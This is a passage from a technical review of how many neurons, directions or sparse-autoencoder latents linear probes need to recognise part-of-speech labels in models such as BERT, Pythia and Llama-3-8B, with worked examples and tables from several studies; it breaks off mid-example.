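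In the 2023 study, a new probe trained on random neurons did almost as well as one trained on the top neurons, so the low figure of 28.45% doesn't mean that random neurons lack information about parts of speech. Masking only shows which neurons a trained probe depends on, so a count of the neurons "needed" for a label should come from retraining the probe.

Redundancy also appears in larger and newer models. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama2-7B by how well they indicated the answer in six language tasks, then divided the ranking into 5,504 sets of 64. Accuracy fell gradually from the first set to the last, and even the lowest-ranked neurons did better than the random baseline. The paper calls such neurons "broadly distributed and substitutable". Wang and colleagues likewise infer from their random sets that most layers carry information about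 grammaticality.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest a way to get a meaningful count despite the redundancy. They looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security". Usually one to five neurons stood out, but each of the top 50 still did well alone. As they let the probe use more neurons, its loss fell steadily and then levelled off. They think the point where it levelled off may indicate how many neurons the model really uses for the compound. That number can be much larger than the minimum needed for accurate classification, because extra neurons help distinguish the compound from similar phrases.

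A researcher could measure redundancy for a single label by finding a small set of neurons that predicts it well, removing those neurons and repeating the search until no set of that size predicts the label well. If a probe needed only two neurons to predict TO, but BERT contained fifty non-overlapping pairs that worked equally well, the label would be localised in the sense that two neurons are enough, but the information would be spread over at least a hundred neurons.

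## Does the count depend on which units are taken as neurons?

A neuron count depends on the axes along which the activations are measured. Most of the counts so far treat each dimension of a layer's output as a neuron. Measuring the same activations along other axes could give different counts without losing any information.

### The same information on different axes

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, x₁ and x₂, and a label applies whenever x₁ is positive. A probe then needs only x₁. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that each word gets two new numbers:

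y₁ = (x₁ + x₂) / √2

y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) / √2

The distances between words stay the same, and (y₁ − y₂) / √2 gives x₁ back. A linear probe that reads both new neurons is therefore exactly as accurate as before, but the label's count has risen from one to two. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, the sign of y₁ alone gives the right answer only 75% of the time. For a label that applies whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive, the same rotation would lower the count from two to one.

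The rotation raises the elastic net's L1 penalty but leaves its L2 penalty unchanged. The probe's weights change from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). The L2 penalty depends on the sum of their squares, which stays at 1, while the L1 penalty depends on the sum of their absolute values, which rises from 1 to 1.41. If a rotation spread one weight evenly over the 768 neurons of a BERT layer, the L1 sum would rise from 1 to √768, or about 28.

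The choice of units can decide whether a label gets any weight at all. With the L1 penalty that Durrani and colleagues used for BERT, a neuron can have a nonzero weight for the word "to" only if its average activation shifts by at least about 0.04 on that word. A shift of 1 on a single neuron is well above that threshold. If a rotation spreads the same shift evenly over 768 neurons, each shifts by only 0.036, and all the weights for "to" stay at zero.

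With only an L2 penalty, the probe would make the same predictions however the axes were rotated, but the count would change. If all of a label's weight is on one neuron, the count at 25% of the weight mass is one. After a random rotation, the label's weights would roughly follow a bell curve, and it would take about 74 of the 768 neurons to reach 25%.

A linear probe scores each label along a single direction, which its weights define, no matter how many neurons it uses. The neuron count depends on how that direction lies relative to the neuron axes.

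### Do a layer's outputs have meaningful axes?

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, a vector called the residual stream. The layer's output is the total at that point. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains that, in principle, rotating this vector and adjusting the weight matrices to match leaves the model's function unchanged. (This isn't quite exact in BERT, because each layer ends by rescaling every dimension separately.) The architecture therefore gives little reason to expect "noun" or "plural" to lie along one axis rather than between several.

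Training can still favour some axes. One possible cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. For each property, they found the neuron that correlated best with it on one part of the data and measured the correlation on another part. Then they rotated the activations at random and repeated the test. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

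The choice of units made a small but consistent difference. When the targets were the neurons of other models, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell for every pair of models. It also fell on average for each type of linguistic property, by 0.018 for syntax and by 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word relates to the senses.

But the original axes were far from the best. De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that gave the highest correlations, and it beat the original axes on every target in all 12 models. A single rotation shared by all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate one for each. Counting neurons after such a rotation might therefore give lower counts for many properties at once.

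The most relevant result for neuron counts comes from de Varda and colleagues, who standardised each neuron and then trained linear probes with only an L2 penalty. In every model, the probe weights were concentrated on fewer axes when the axes were the original neurons than after random rotations. Since the L2 penalty doesn't favour any axes, the concentration must come from the activations. However, they did not test part of speech or BERT.

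Most of the effect develops during training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 after it.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives a reason not to attach too much importance to these axes. Oskin trained small GPT-2-type models from different random seeds and aligned them by the directions from which they read their predictions. After alignment, the directions for a given concept in different models were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. Building any of 13 different rotations into the network also did not change its quality.

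These findings are compatible, because a small preference for certain axes leaves most of the arrangement to chance. They suggest that retraining BERT from another seed could change which neurons a label needs, and perhaps how many. Oskin also found that concepts rotate together from one layer to the next, so a label could lie close to one axis in one layer and between many axes in the next.

To check how much the label counts depend on the axes, a researcher could rotate each layer's activations at random, retrain the elastic-net probe with the same penalties, and count again. If TO still had far fewer neurons than NNPS, the difference would not depend on BERT's own axes. The studies of neurons per label don't include this check.

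### Neurons inside the feed-forward layers

The feed-forward part of each transformer layer computes a larger set of numbers from its input, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and combines the results into its output. BERT has 3,072 of these feed-forward neurons per layer. The choice of axes affects the computation here because the function acts on each neuron separately.

A nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (0, −1.41), and the function turns it into (0, 0). No later rotation can recover the lost 1. Researchers say that units passed through such a function have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" only for these units, so by their definition the label counts for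 BERT are not counts of neurons.

The choice of unit can change a count by a factor of about 100. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units in Llama 3.1 8B that make it choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They kept the selected units active and held the others at their average values. They needed about 100 times fewer units when the units were feed-forward neurons than when they were dimensions of the feed-forward part's output, even though that output is only a linear combination of the same neurons. They counted units that affect the model's predictions, not units that a probe needs, so the factor may be different for linguistic labels.

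Gurnee and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of axes matters, using the feed-forward neurons that detect compound words in an early part of Pythia 1B. The best single neurons identified the compounds better than the best single axes did after a random transformation. They think the test understates the difference, because the probe only had to distinguish a compound from word pairs that shared one of its words.

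### Superposition

Even when the axes are meaningful, a feature may not have its own neuron, because a model can store more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature a direction that spans several neurons, which is called superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other, but the interference matters less if the features rarely occur together.

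Part-of-speech labels are well suited to this, since a word in a sentence normally has only one. Two neurons are enough for five labels if their directions are evenly spaced around a circle:

| Label | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 2 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | 2 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 1 |

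A yes-or-no linear probe can recognise label A from neuron 1 alone, because A has the highest value there. For B and E, neuron 2 is enough. C and D have the same value on neuron 1, and their values on neuron 2 fall between those of other labels, so the probe needs both neurons to recognise either one. All five labels have one direction each and equally close neighbours, so C and D have higher counts only because of where the axes happen to lie.

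Gurnee and colleagues found a real example of superposition in three neurons from one layer. All three respond to "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases, so none is reliable alone. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other word pairs.

A high count can also mean that a label combines several narrower features. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athletes, so a probe for "athlete" could need several neurons without any superposition. When a label combines narrower features, usually only one of its neurons is active on a single word, whereas in superposition several are active together.

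Nouns could easily be such a union, with different neurons for places, people and quantities. The count alone doesn't show how many of the top neurons for NN are active on the same noun, which would be useful to know.

### Probes limited to k feed-forward neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained k-neuron probes on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have between 12,288 and 524,288 feed-forward neurons. The data included 16 part-of-speech labels from Universal Dependencies, such as interjections, determiners, nouns and proper nouns. The researchers used balanced class weights in training.

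Across all the properties and models they studied, a single well-chosen neuron already did well. The table gives the average F1 score in the best layer for three ways of choosing the neurons:

| Way of choosing | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
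| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |

Model size made little difference to the number of neurons needed for parts of speech, but larger models needed fewer for some other properties, such as programming languages and facts about people. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even the smallest models learn parts of speech, while rarer features get their own neurons only in larger ones. A larger model can also need more neurons for a property. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in computer code.

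These results don't show whether interjections need fewer feed-forward neurons than nouns. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the curves for different values of k over all 16 labels, and for individual labels they charted only the best single neuron.

Neurons don't always match the linguistic labels. In the largest Pythia model, one neuron is active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs. Another is active on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. A probe for "verb" may need both neurons simply because the label groups words that activate different neurons.

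Prefixes and suffixes were an exception to the good results with few neurons. A probe with all the neurons could identify them fairly well, but probes with small sets could not. Gurnee and colleagues think feed-forward neurons don't need to detect what is already in a token's embedding. The same could be true of "to", whose label depends only on the word itself, so its low count in BERT's layer outputs might not carry over to feed-forward neurons.

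*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) extends this approach to newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. It uses 113 yes-or-no tasks to compare feed-forward neurons with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using units that are rarely active. The neurons did as well as the transcoders or better in every model.

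Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a good score can be misleading. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, meaning that on average they ranked a random example of the phrase above a random counterexample almost 99% of the time. But the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, while for the transcoder units it did in 75.6% of cases. So even when a probe needs only one neuron for a label, that neuron may not specialise in it.

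A classifier could reliably predict the next word's part of speech from the neurons that Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected in Llama-3-8B. Neither of these newer studies reports how many neurons each label needs.

### Counting directions instead of neurons

Counting directions instead of neurons avoids dependence on the choice of axes. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, trained probes that first compress a word's vector to d numbers, each of which can combine all the neurons. They looked for the smallest d that kept accuracy within 5 points of the best. Rotating the activations wouldn't change this number, because the compression could undo the rotation.

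For all 45 part-of-speech labels together, the probes needed 4 dimensions in BERT's embedding layer and 10 in its last layer. Probes for the control task, which gives each word a random label, needed between 26 and 256. When Hernandez and Andreas instead removed individual neurons, the probe needed more than half of the 768. They call this an upper bound because their search could miss smaller sets. They also didn't retrain the probe as they removed neurons, which raises the number further.

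The small number of dimensions may partly reflect the choice of probe and tolerance. The probes were nonlinear, so they could fit many labels into a few dimensions. Linear probes did slightly worse. A probe could also get every interjection and plural name wrong and still fall within the 5-point tolerance.

This method is of little use for a single label, because a linear yes-or-no probe always needs exactly one direction. Hernandez and Andreas applied it to groups of labels and needed 4 dimensions to tell the four noun labels apart, but only 3 for the six verb labels. That difference is small, and the neuron counts were high for both groups. Hernandez and Andreas did not compare either group with function words.

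### The shape of each label's cloud

Another approach is to treat the words with one label as a cloud of points and measure how many dimensions it fills. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* for static word embeddings, which normally give a word the same vector in every sentence. They trained the vectors on Wikipedia text with part-of-speech tags, so "run" has one vector as a noun and another as a verb.

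They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance. Rotating the points rotates these directions too, so the number stays the same. The table shows the results for 300-dimensional vectors trained by predicting only the words directly next to each word. Sample size is the same within each column but differs between columns, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

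| Class | Words seen at least 100,000 times | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 134 | 133 | 182 |
| Proper nouns | 130 | 134 | 187 |
| Adjectives | 124 | 126 | 180 |
| Verbs | 112 | 121 | 179 |
| Adverbs | – | 109 | 172 |
| Other words | 55 | 61 | 140 |

Among frequent words, this is close to the order of the neuron counts, with nouns and names high and "other words" far lower. But "other words" includes numerals and symbols as well as determiners and pronouns, and Xue and colleagues removed common prepositions from the text. The match also disappears for rarer words. Among those seen 100 to 1,000 times, every class needs 192 to 204 dimensions.

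A second measure gives only partly the same result. Xue and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to keep 80% of a word's ten nearest neighbours. In the most frequent group, nouns needed 175 dimensions, verbs 125 and other words 50. Among words seen 1,000 to 10,000 times, other words needed 250, more than either nouns or verbs.

Neither measure shows how hard a label is to recognise. The points for a label can fill 134 dimensions, but if a single flat boundary separates them from all other points, a probe needs only one direction to recognise the label.

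*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) measures separation more directly, in BERT and similar models. It treats each label's cloud as a manifold and calculates three properties that don't depend on the axes:

- The radius is the size of the cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin.
- The dimension is the number of directions in which the cloud extends, counting only the points that affect the boundary.
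- The capacity is the number of clouds per dimension at which a linear classifier can separate about half of all random divisions of the clouds into two groups.

Small, flat clouds are easier to separate, so they give a higher capacity. The study drew 50 tokens for each of the 33 most common Penn Treebank labels, so differences in frequency between those labels can't explain the results.

In BERT's embedding layer, closed classes are well separated, while open classes overlap heavily. This fits the low neuron counts for function words and the high counts for nouns. The difference shrinks in later layers, as the cloud of vectors for each closed class grows in radius and dimension and becomes harder to separate, while the clouds for open classes hardly change. Closed classes probably spread out because every "the" starts with nearly the same vector and then takes in information from its sentence.

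For ambiguous words, meaning those that occur with at least three labels, however, the part-of-speech clouds become easier to separate after the embedding layer, most of all in the middle layers. The embedding layer can't distinguish two uses of the same word, so the model has to add that information from context.

A probe that reads all 13 of BERT's layers at once can therefore recognise many function words from the embedding layer, where they are easiest to separate. If the geometry explains the low counts, then counting neurons separately for each layer should give a large gap between function words and nouns in the embedding layer and a smaller gap in the last layer. The manifold study can't be used to test this explanation for interjections, which also have a low count, because they are too rare in the Penn Treebank to be among the 33 labels.

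## Do the counts look the same in the latents of a sparse autoencoder?

The counts are only partly the same. In Llama-3-8B, conjunctions and determiners need few latents of a sparse autoencoder, just as determiners needed few neurons in BERT and its relatives. Interjections need few latents by one way of counting, but slightly more than nouns by another.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. It turns each activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, called latents, and sets nearly all of them to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few that remain:

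z = TopK(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the rebuilt vector ĥ as close to h as possible. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) explains that without the limit on active latents, the network could copy each neuron into its own latent and leave the remaining latents unused. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature, even where the model uses the same neurons to represent several features (superposition).

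### One probe for each label

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) counted latents for the 17 part-of-speech labels of Universal Dependencies. They ran Llama-3-8B on the GUM corpus, which has 252,284 tokens of English from academic writing, news, social media and other genres, and took the vectors from layer 30 of 32. An autoencoder published by the research group EleutherAI turned each vector of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 latents, of which 130,246 were active at least once in the corpus.

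For each label, they trained a separate yes-or-no probe on the latents, with an L1 penalty and balanced class weights. Unlike in the BERT counts, a label's weights don't depend on how the scheme divides up the other labels, and the penalty doesn't put rare labels at a disadvantage.

A word split into several tokens gets the latents of its first token, because averaging over the tokens might dilute the signal. But Llama-3-8B processes text from left to right, so the latents at the first token of a long name are computed without access to its ending. Function words are nearly always a single token, so this mainly makes the open classes harder to recognise.

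### Two counts that disagree

The first count is the number of latents that the probe uses at all. With β_ℓ,c for the weight that connects latent ℓ to label c, it is

N_c = number of latents with β_ℓ,c ≠ 0

This count would not have worked for BERT, but the solver that Bondielli and colleagues used sets useless weights to exactly zero.

The second count is based on coverage. They rank a label's latents by weight, keeping only the positive ones, and take the top k. Coverage is the share of the label's tokens on which at least one of these latents is active:

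Cov_c(k) = (tokens of label c with at least one of the top k latents active) / (all tokens of label c)

The count is the smallest k for which coverage reaches 95%. The paper gives it as a percentage of the first count, so multiplying the two gives the number of latents. For nouns, 0.34% of 10,043 is 34. The table lists the results in order of coverage, with the number of tokens in the training text.

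| Label | Class | Tokens | Latents with non-zero weight | Latents for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunctions | closed | 5,854 | 645 | 4 |
| Punctuation | other | 24,563 | 2,129 | 7 |
| Particles | closed | 4,314 | 1,694 | 8 |
| Determiners | closed | 14,307 | 2,647 | 11 |
| Numerals | closed | 3,368 | 1,001 | 12 |
| Adpositions | closed | 16,655 | 6,511 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | closed | 2,878 | 3,762 | 17 |
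| Pronouns | closed | 15,197 | 2,623 | 20 |
| Symbols | other | 281 | 460 | 26 |
| Auxiliaries | closed | 9,682 | 2,651 | 28 |
| Nouns | open | 29,289 | 10,043 | 34 |
| Interjections | open | 1,860 | 1,010 | 38 |
| Verbs | open | 18,642 | 7,404 | 52 |
| Proper nouns | open | 10,144 | 5,252 | 60 |
| Adverbs | open | 8,556 | 5,218 | 72 |
| Adjectives | open | 11,489 | 8,877 | 81 |
| Unclassified words (X) | other | 331 | 916 | 82 |

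By coverage, every closed class needs fewer latents (at most 28) than any open class (at least 34). The non-zero counts of the two groups overlap, since adpositions, a closed class, have more latents than proper nouns or adverbs, which are open.

Interjections have about a tenth as many non-zero latents as nouns, which resembles the low count for UH in BERT. But they need 38 latents for coverage, four more than nouns. Adpositions show the opposite pattern: they have the highest non-zero count of any closed class but need only 16 latents for coverage.

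Bondielli and colleagues report a mean of 7,927 non-zero latents for open classes and 3,282 for closed ones. These means weight each label by its number of tokens, so nouns count almost 16 times as much as interjections. If every label counts equally, the means are about 6,301 and 2,692, and the ratio between the classes hardly changes. Interjections are an exception that the published averages hide. They are an open class, but their count of 1,010 is far below either closed-class mean.

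### Why the counts differ

The coverage count includes only the latents at the top of the list, while the non-zero count also includes a long tail of latents with small weights. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found such a tail in the same model when they measured how much each latent affected probes for number, gender and tense. A few latents accounted for most of the effect, and many others had small effects.

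The small L1 penalty helps to explain why the tail is so long. The software multiplies the summed loss by 0.1 instead of multiplying the penalty by a constant. With 177,410 training tokens, this is equivalent to an L1 penalty of about 0.00006 on the average loss. The penalty for BERT's part-of-speech probe was 0.001, but the comparison is rough because latents and neurons have different scales.

The length of the tail also depends on how many tokens a label has, even with balanced weights. There are only 1,860 interjections, against 29,289 nouns, so the probe has far fewer unusual cases to fix by adding another latent. Per token, interjections have more non-zero latents than nouns, at 0.54 against 0.34. Bondielli and colleagues mention the rarity of interjections as a possible cause. Retraining the noun probe with only 1,860 nouns would show how much of the gap remains.

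For adpositions, a few latents can cover common words such as "of" and "in", but the probe needs many more for the exceptions. Bondielli and colleagues point out that adpositions such as "after" and "since" can also introduce adverbial clauses, where they have a different label.

The sizes of the largest weights are closer to what the BERT studies measured. The top latent has a weight of about 5.5 for determiners, 4.3 for coordinating conjunctions and 2.7 for pronouns, but only about 0.8 for adjectives, proper nouns and adverbs. When one latent dominates, fewer latents are needed to reach 25% of the weight mass, so these weights fit the low BERT counts for function words. Bondielli and colleagues don't report the weight mass, so the two models can't yet be compared on that measure.

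### The order reverses between layers

Bondielli and colleagues repeated the analysis with autoencoders for layers 2 and 15. They give the coverage counts of four labels:

| Label | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adpositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| Nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |

A probe needs almost six times as many latents for adpositions as for nouns at layer 2, but about half as many at layer 30. The non-zero counts are higher for nouns at both layers, going from 9,024 to 10,043 for nouns and from 4,955 to 6,511 for adpositions.

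Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the latents for individual labels change between layers while the overall pattern stays the same. The total does stay similar, with 530 different latents in the groups for all labels together at layer 2, 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30. But the contrast between function words and nouns changes, and layer 2 alone would suggest that nouns are localised and adpositions are distributed.

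The layer 2 result is also odd because adpositions should be easy to recognise early in a model. In BERT, the vectors for closed classes were easiest to separate in the embedding layer. A high coverage count therefore can't simply mean that a label is hard to recognise. The autoencoder may have a latent for each preposition but only a handful of broad latents that cover the nouns.

### Coverage ignores false alarms

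A latent that was active on every word in the corpus would cover 100% of the words with any given label. Any label whose probe ranked this latent first would therefore have a coverage count of one, even though knowing that the latent was active would not help identify words with that label.

Real autoencoders have latents that are partly like this. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and found that some of them track parts of speech. When they removed the directions of these latents from a model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, it learned hardly any dense latents, so they aren't just accidents of training. If a noun probe gives a large weight to a latent that is active on most content words, it will need few latents to reach 95% coverage. This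 may be why nouns, the most varied class, need fewer latents than verbs or adjectives.

To see how specific the groups are, Bondielli and colleagues used text that had played no part in choosing them. Let M_c,c′ be the share of tokens with label c on which the group for label c′ has at least one active latent. The distinctiveness of a label is then

D(c) = M_c,c / Σ_c′ M_c,c′

D is 1 if a label's tokens activate only their own group, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if they activate all 17 groups equally often. The average was 0.27, well above chance but far below 1. At layer 2 it was only 0.15, which is consistent with broad latents keeping the noun count low there.

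Dividing M_c,c by D(c) gives the number of groups that are active on an average token of the label:

| Label | Own group active | Distinctiveness | Groups active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 94.9% | 0.336 | 2.8 |
| Determiners | 97.7% | 0.350 | 2.8 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 97.6% | 0.261 | 3.7 |
| Pronouns | 97.0% | 0.225 | 4.3 |
| Interjections | 92.4% | 0.093 | 9.9 |

An average interjection therefore activates ten of the 17 groups. Bondielli and colleagues suspect that the cause is the annotation, which gives the interjection label to many words that have other labels elsewhere. The study's text describes D as a measure of whether a group is active only on its own label's tokens, but the formula adds up the groups active on one label's tokens.

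A classifier that chose among all 17 labels using the 498 pooled latents had the same problem. It found 89% of the 1,860 interjections in the text, but only 36% of the roughly 4,600 words it labelled as interjections were interjections. So the 38 latents, taken together, are active on almost every interjection, but they aren't enough to distinguish interjections from other words. The four latents for coordinating conjunctions are easier to trust because the classifier's precision and recall for that label were both about 96%, although it could also use the other groups' latents.

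False alarms were also common in short made-up sentences such as "I see the dog". The groups for the right labels were active 94% of the time, but only 19% of all group activations were correct. One cause was a set of latents that respond to the first word of a sentence, whatever it is. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of the sentence, these latents responded to the number instead of "I".

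A better count would require the latents to be silent on other words. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, built such a condition into their search for latents in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 145 English and Chinese features, they wrote 50 pairs of sentences that differ only in that feature, such as a plural ending. They then combined two probabilities for each latent:

- sufficiency: if the latent is off without the feature, how often does adding the feature switch it on?
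- necessity: if the latent is on with the feature, how often does removing the feature switch it off?

A latent that is always active has a necessity of zero. The score is the harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency, so it is low if either is low. For English word-form features, the selected latents had an average score of 0.75. Jing and colleagues scored latents one at a time and didn't count how many a feature needs, but the same two conditions would work for groups of latents.

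### Categories or words?

Bondielli and colleagues interpret the order of their coverage counts mainly as "a gradient in lexical variability", because one or a few latents for each word form could cover a small class without representing the category. In their made-up sentences, the activity of the determiner latents was constant when the determiner was always "the", and varied only when the sentences also used "a" and "an" or left the determiner out.

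The comparison with the embedding layer supports this reading:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents, layer 30 | 88% | 0.78 |
| Model's own activations, layer 30 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Embedding layer | 88% | 0.78 |

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. A probe on the embedding layer can't use context. The latents come from near the end of the model, after 30 layers that can use context, but the probe does no better with them than with the embedding layer.

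Their control task seems to point the other way. When they gave each word type a random label, the probe was right 54% of the time, with a macro F1 of 0.42. From the gap to the real task, they conclude that word identity plays only a minor role. (The text gives the real probe's macro F1 as 0.97, but the table has 0.78, and only 0.78 matches the gap of 34 to 37 points that they report.)

An average over all tokens can't rule out that the probe recognises function words entirely from memory. Closed-class words and punctuation make up 54.6% of the training text, and a probe that memorised their random labels but got every other word wrong would score almost exactly what the control probe scored. That match may well be a coincidence. The result is more informative about nouns, whose thousands of forms are much harder to memorise.

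The two results can both be right, because probing the embedding layer tests whether the probe needs the sentence, not whether it memorises. A noun's embedding resembles those of other nouns, so a probe can recognise a new noun without having memorised it. The probe loses this advantage when the labels are random. The embedding result matters more for the small groups of the closed classes, and it gives no reason to think that these groups represent anything beyond the words themselves.

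Interjections are also an exception to this explanation. GUM has far fewer interjection forms than noun forms, yet interjections need slightly more latents for coverage. This may be because their forms have little in common with each other.

### Where the information is

In one respect, latents are clearly more localised than neurons. The 498 latents in the groups are 0.4% of the total, and a classifier restricted to them was 87% accurate in cross-validation, one point below the autoencoder probe in the table. Replacing some of them with random latents quickly ruined it:

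| Share of the 498 kept | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 49% | 0.41 |
| 0% | 24% | 0.16 |

Labeling every word a noun would be correct 17% of the time. In BERT, by contrast, a new probe trained on a random 5% of the neurons was almost as accurate as one trained on the best 5%. The choice of latents matters more than the choice of neurons partly because latents are sparse. Every neuron has some value on every word, but a latent is zero on most words, so the latents in a small random set are often all zero. The test shows that the chosen latents matter, but it doesn't show that the model keeps parts of speech in separate places.

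The choice of 95% coverage made little difference to this classifier, which lost about five points at a lower threshold that left a third as many latents. Bondielli and colleagues don't say whether the order of the labels stays the same at a lower threshold.

### Do latents make better probes?

If latents matched linguistic categories more closely than neurons do, probes should work better on latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B. They selected up to 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers and trained an L1 probe on them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods applied to the model's own activations.

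For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with latent probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a latent probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including latent probes slightly lowered the average result on new data. Including them brought no average gain with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. Bondielli and colleagues also lost four points of accuracy by using latents instead of the model's own activations. A latent count therefore describes a somewhat worse probe than a neuron count does.

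One task shows that a latent can respond to a particular English phrase rather than to its meaning. The probe classified sentences by whether they contain the phrase "living room", and a single latent had an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French.

Latents for grammatical features can be more general. Brinkmann and colleagues identified the 32 latents with the greatest effect on each probe, in up to 23 languages. Two languages shared up to half of these latents for the same feature, and one latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. A latent that responds to plural nouns in many languages can't be a detector for a few word forms. But the study used 32 latents for every feature, so it doesn't show which features need more. It also didn't compare parts of speech.

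### Another autoencoder could give another count

All the coverage counts come from one model and one autoencoder per layer. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because the latents depend on how the autoencoder was trained.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one with its closest counterpart in the other and called it shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction. Only 30% of latents were shared between autoencoders trained on the feed-forward part of a layer in Llama 3 8B, which had about as many latents as those of Bondielli and colleagues. TopK autoencoders, the type Bondielli and colleagues used, varied more than those trained with an L1 penalty.

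In a smaller model, both autoencoders had a latent for adverbs of frequency such as "often", but only one had a latent for definite articles and other common words in legal text. The nearest match in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Another training run could easily change which latents are in the group for determiners, or how many there are.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents that change from run to run mostly respond to specific, rare word forms and contribute little individually. Together, though, they occupy regions of the activation space that reappear across runs. Different runs seem to divide the same region in different ways. This would affect the counts for open classes most, because those classes contain most of the rare words. A difference of four latents between interjections and nouns is too small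 to be reliable if the counts vary much in this way.

The training objective also matters. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary autoencoders favour features of single words over the topic of a passage. They added a term to the loss that makes a fifth of the latents behave similarly on neighbouring words. When they changed this term to compare each word with a random earlier one instead of the previous one, five-latent probes for part of speech lost 10 points of accuracy. Both versions used the same language model, Pythia-160M. Reaching the old accuracy would presumably have taken more than five latents.

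Autoencoders also divide some categories more finely than linguists do. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent that seemed to respond only to plural nouns for people, such as "children". A probe for plural nouns could therefore need several such latents, even if all plurals have the same effect on the verb form the model predicts.

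## Does the model use the neurons that the probe selects?

The model uses at least some of the neurons that the probe selects. When researchers change neurons that rank highly for tense, number or gender, the model often predicts a different form of the same word. But as of December 2026, no published study appears to have run such a test on the neurons selected for a single part-of-speech label such as TO or NNPS. It is therefore unknown whether the model also uses few neurons for a label when the probe needs only a few.

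A probe shows that information is present, not that the model acts on it. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal for "plural", and the next layer computes

output = 3 × neuron 1 + 0 × neuron 2

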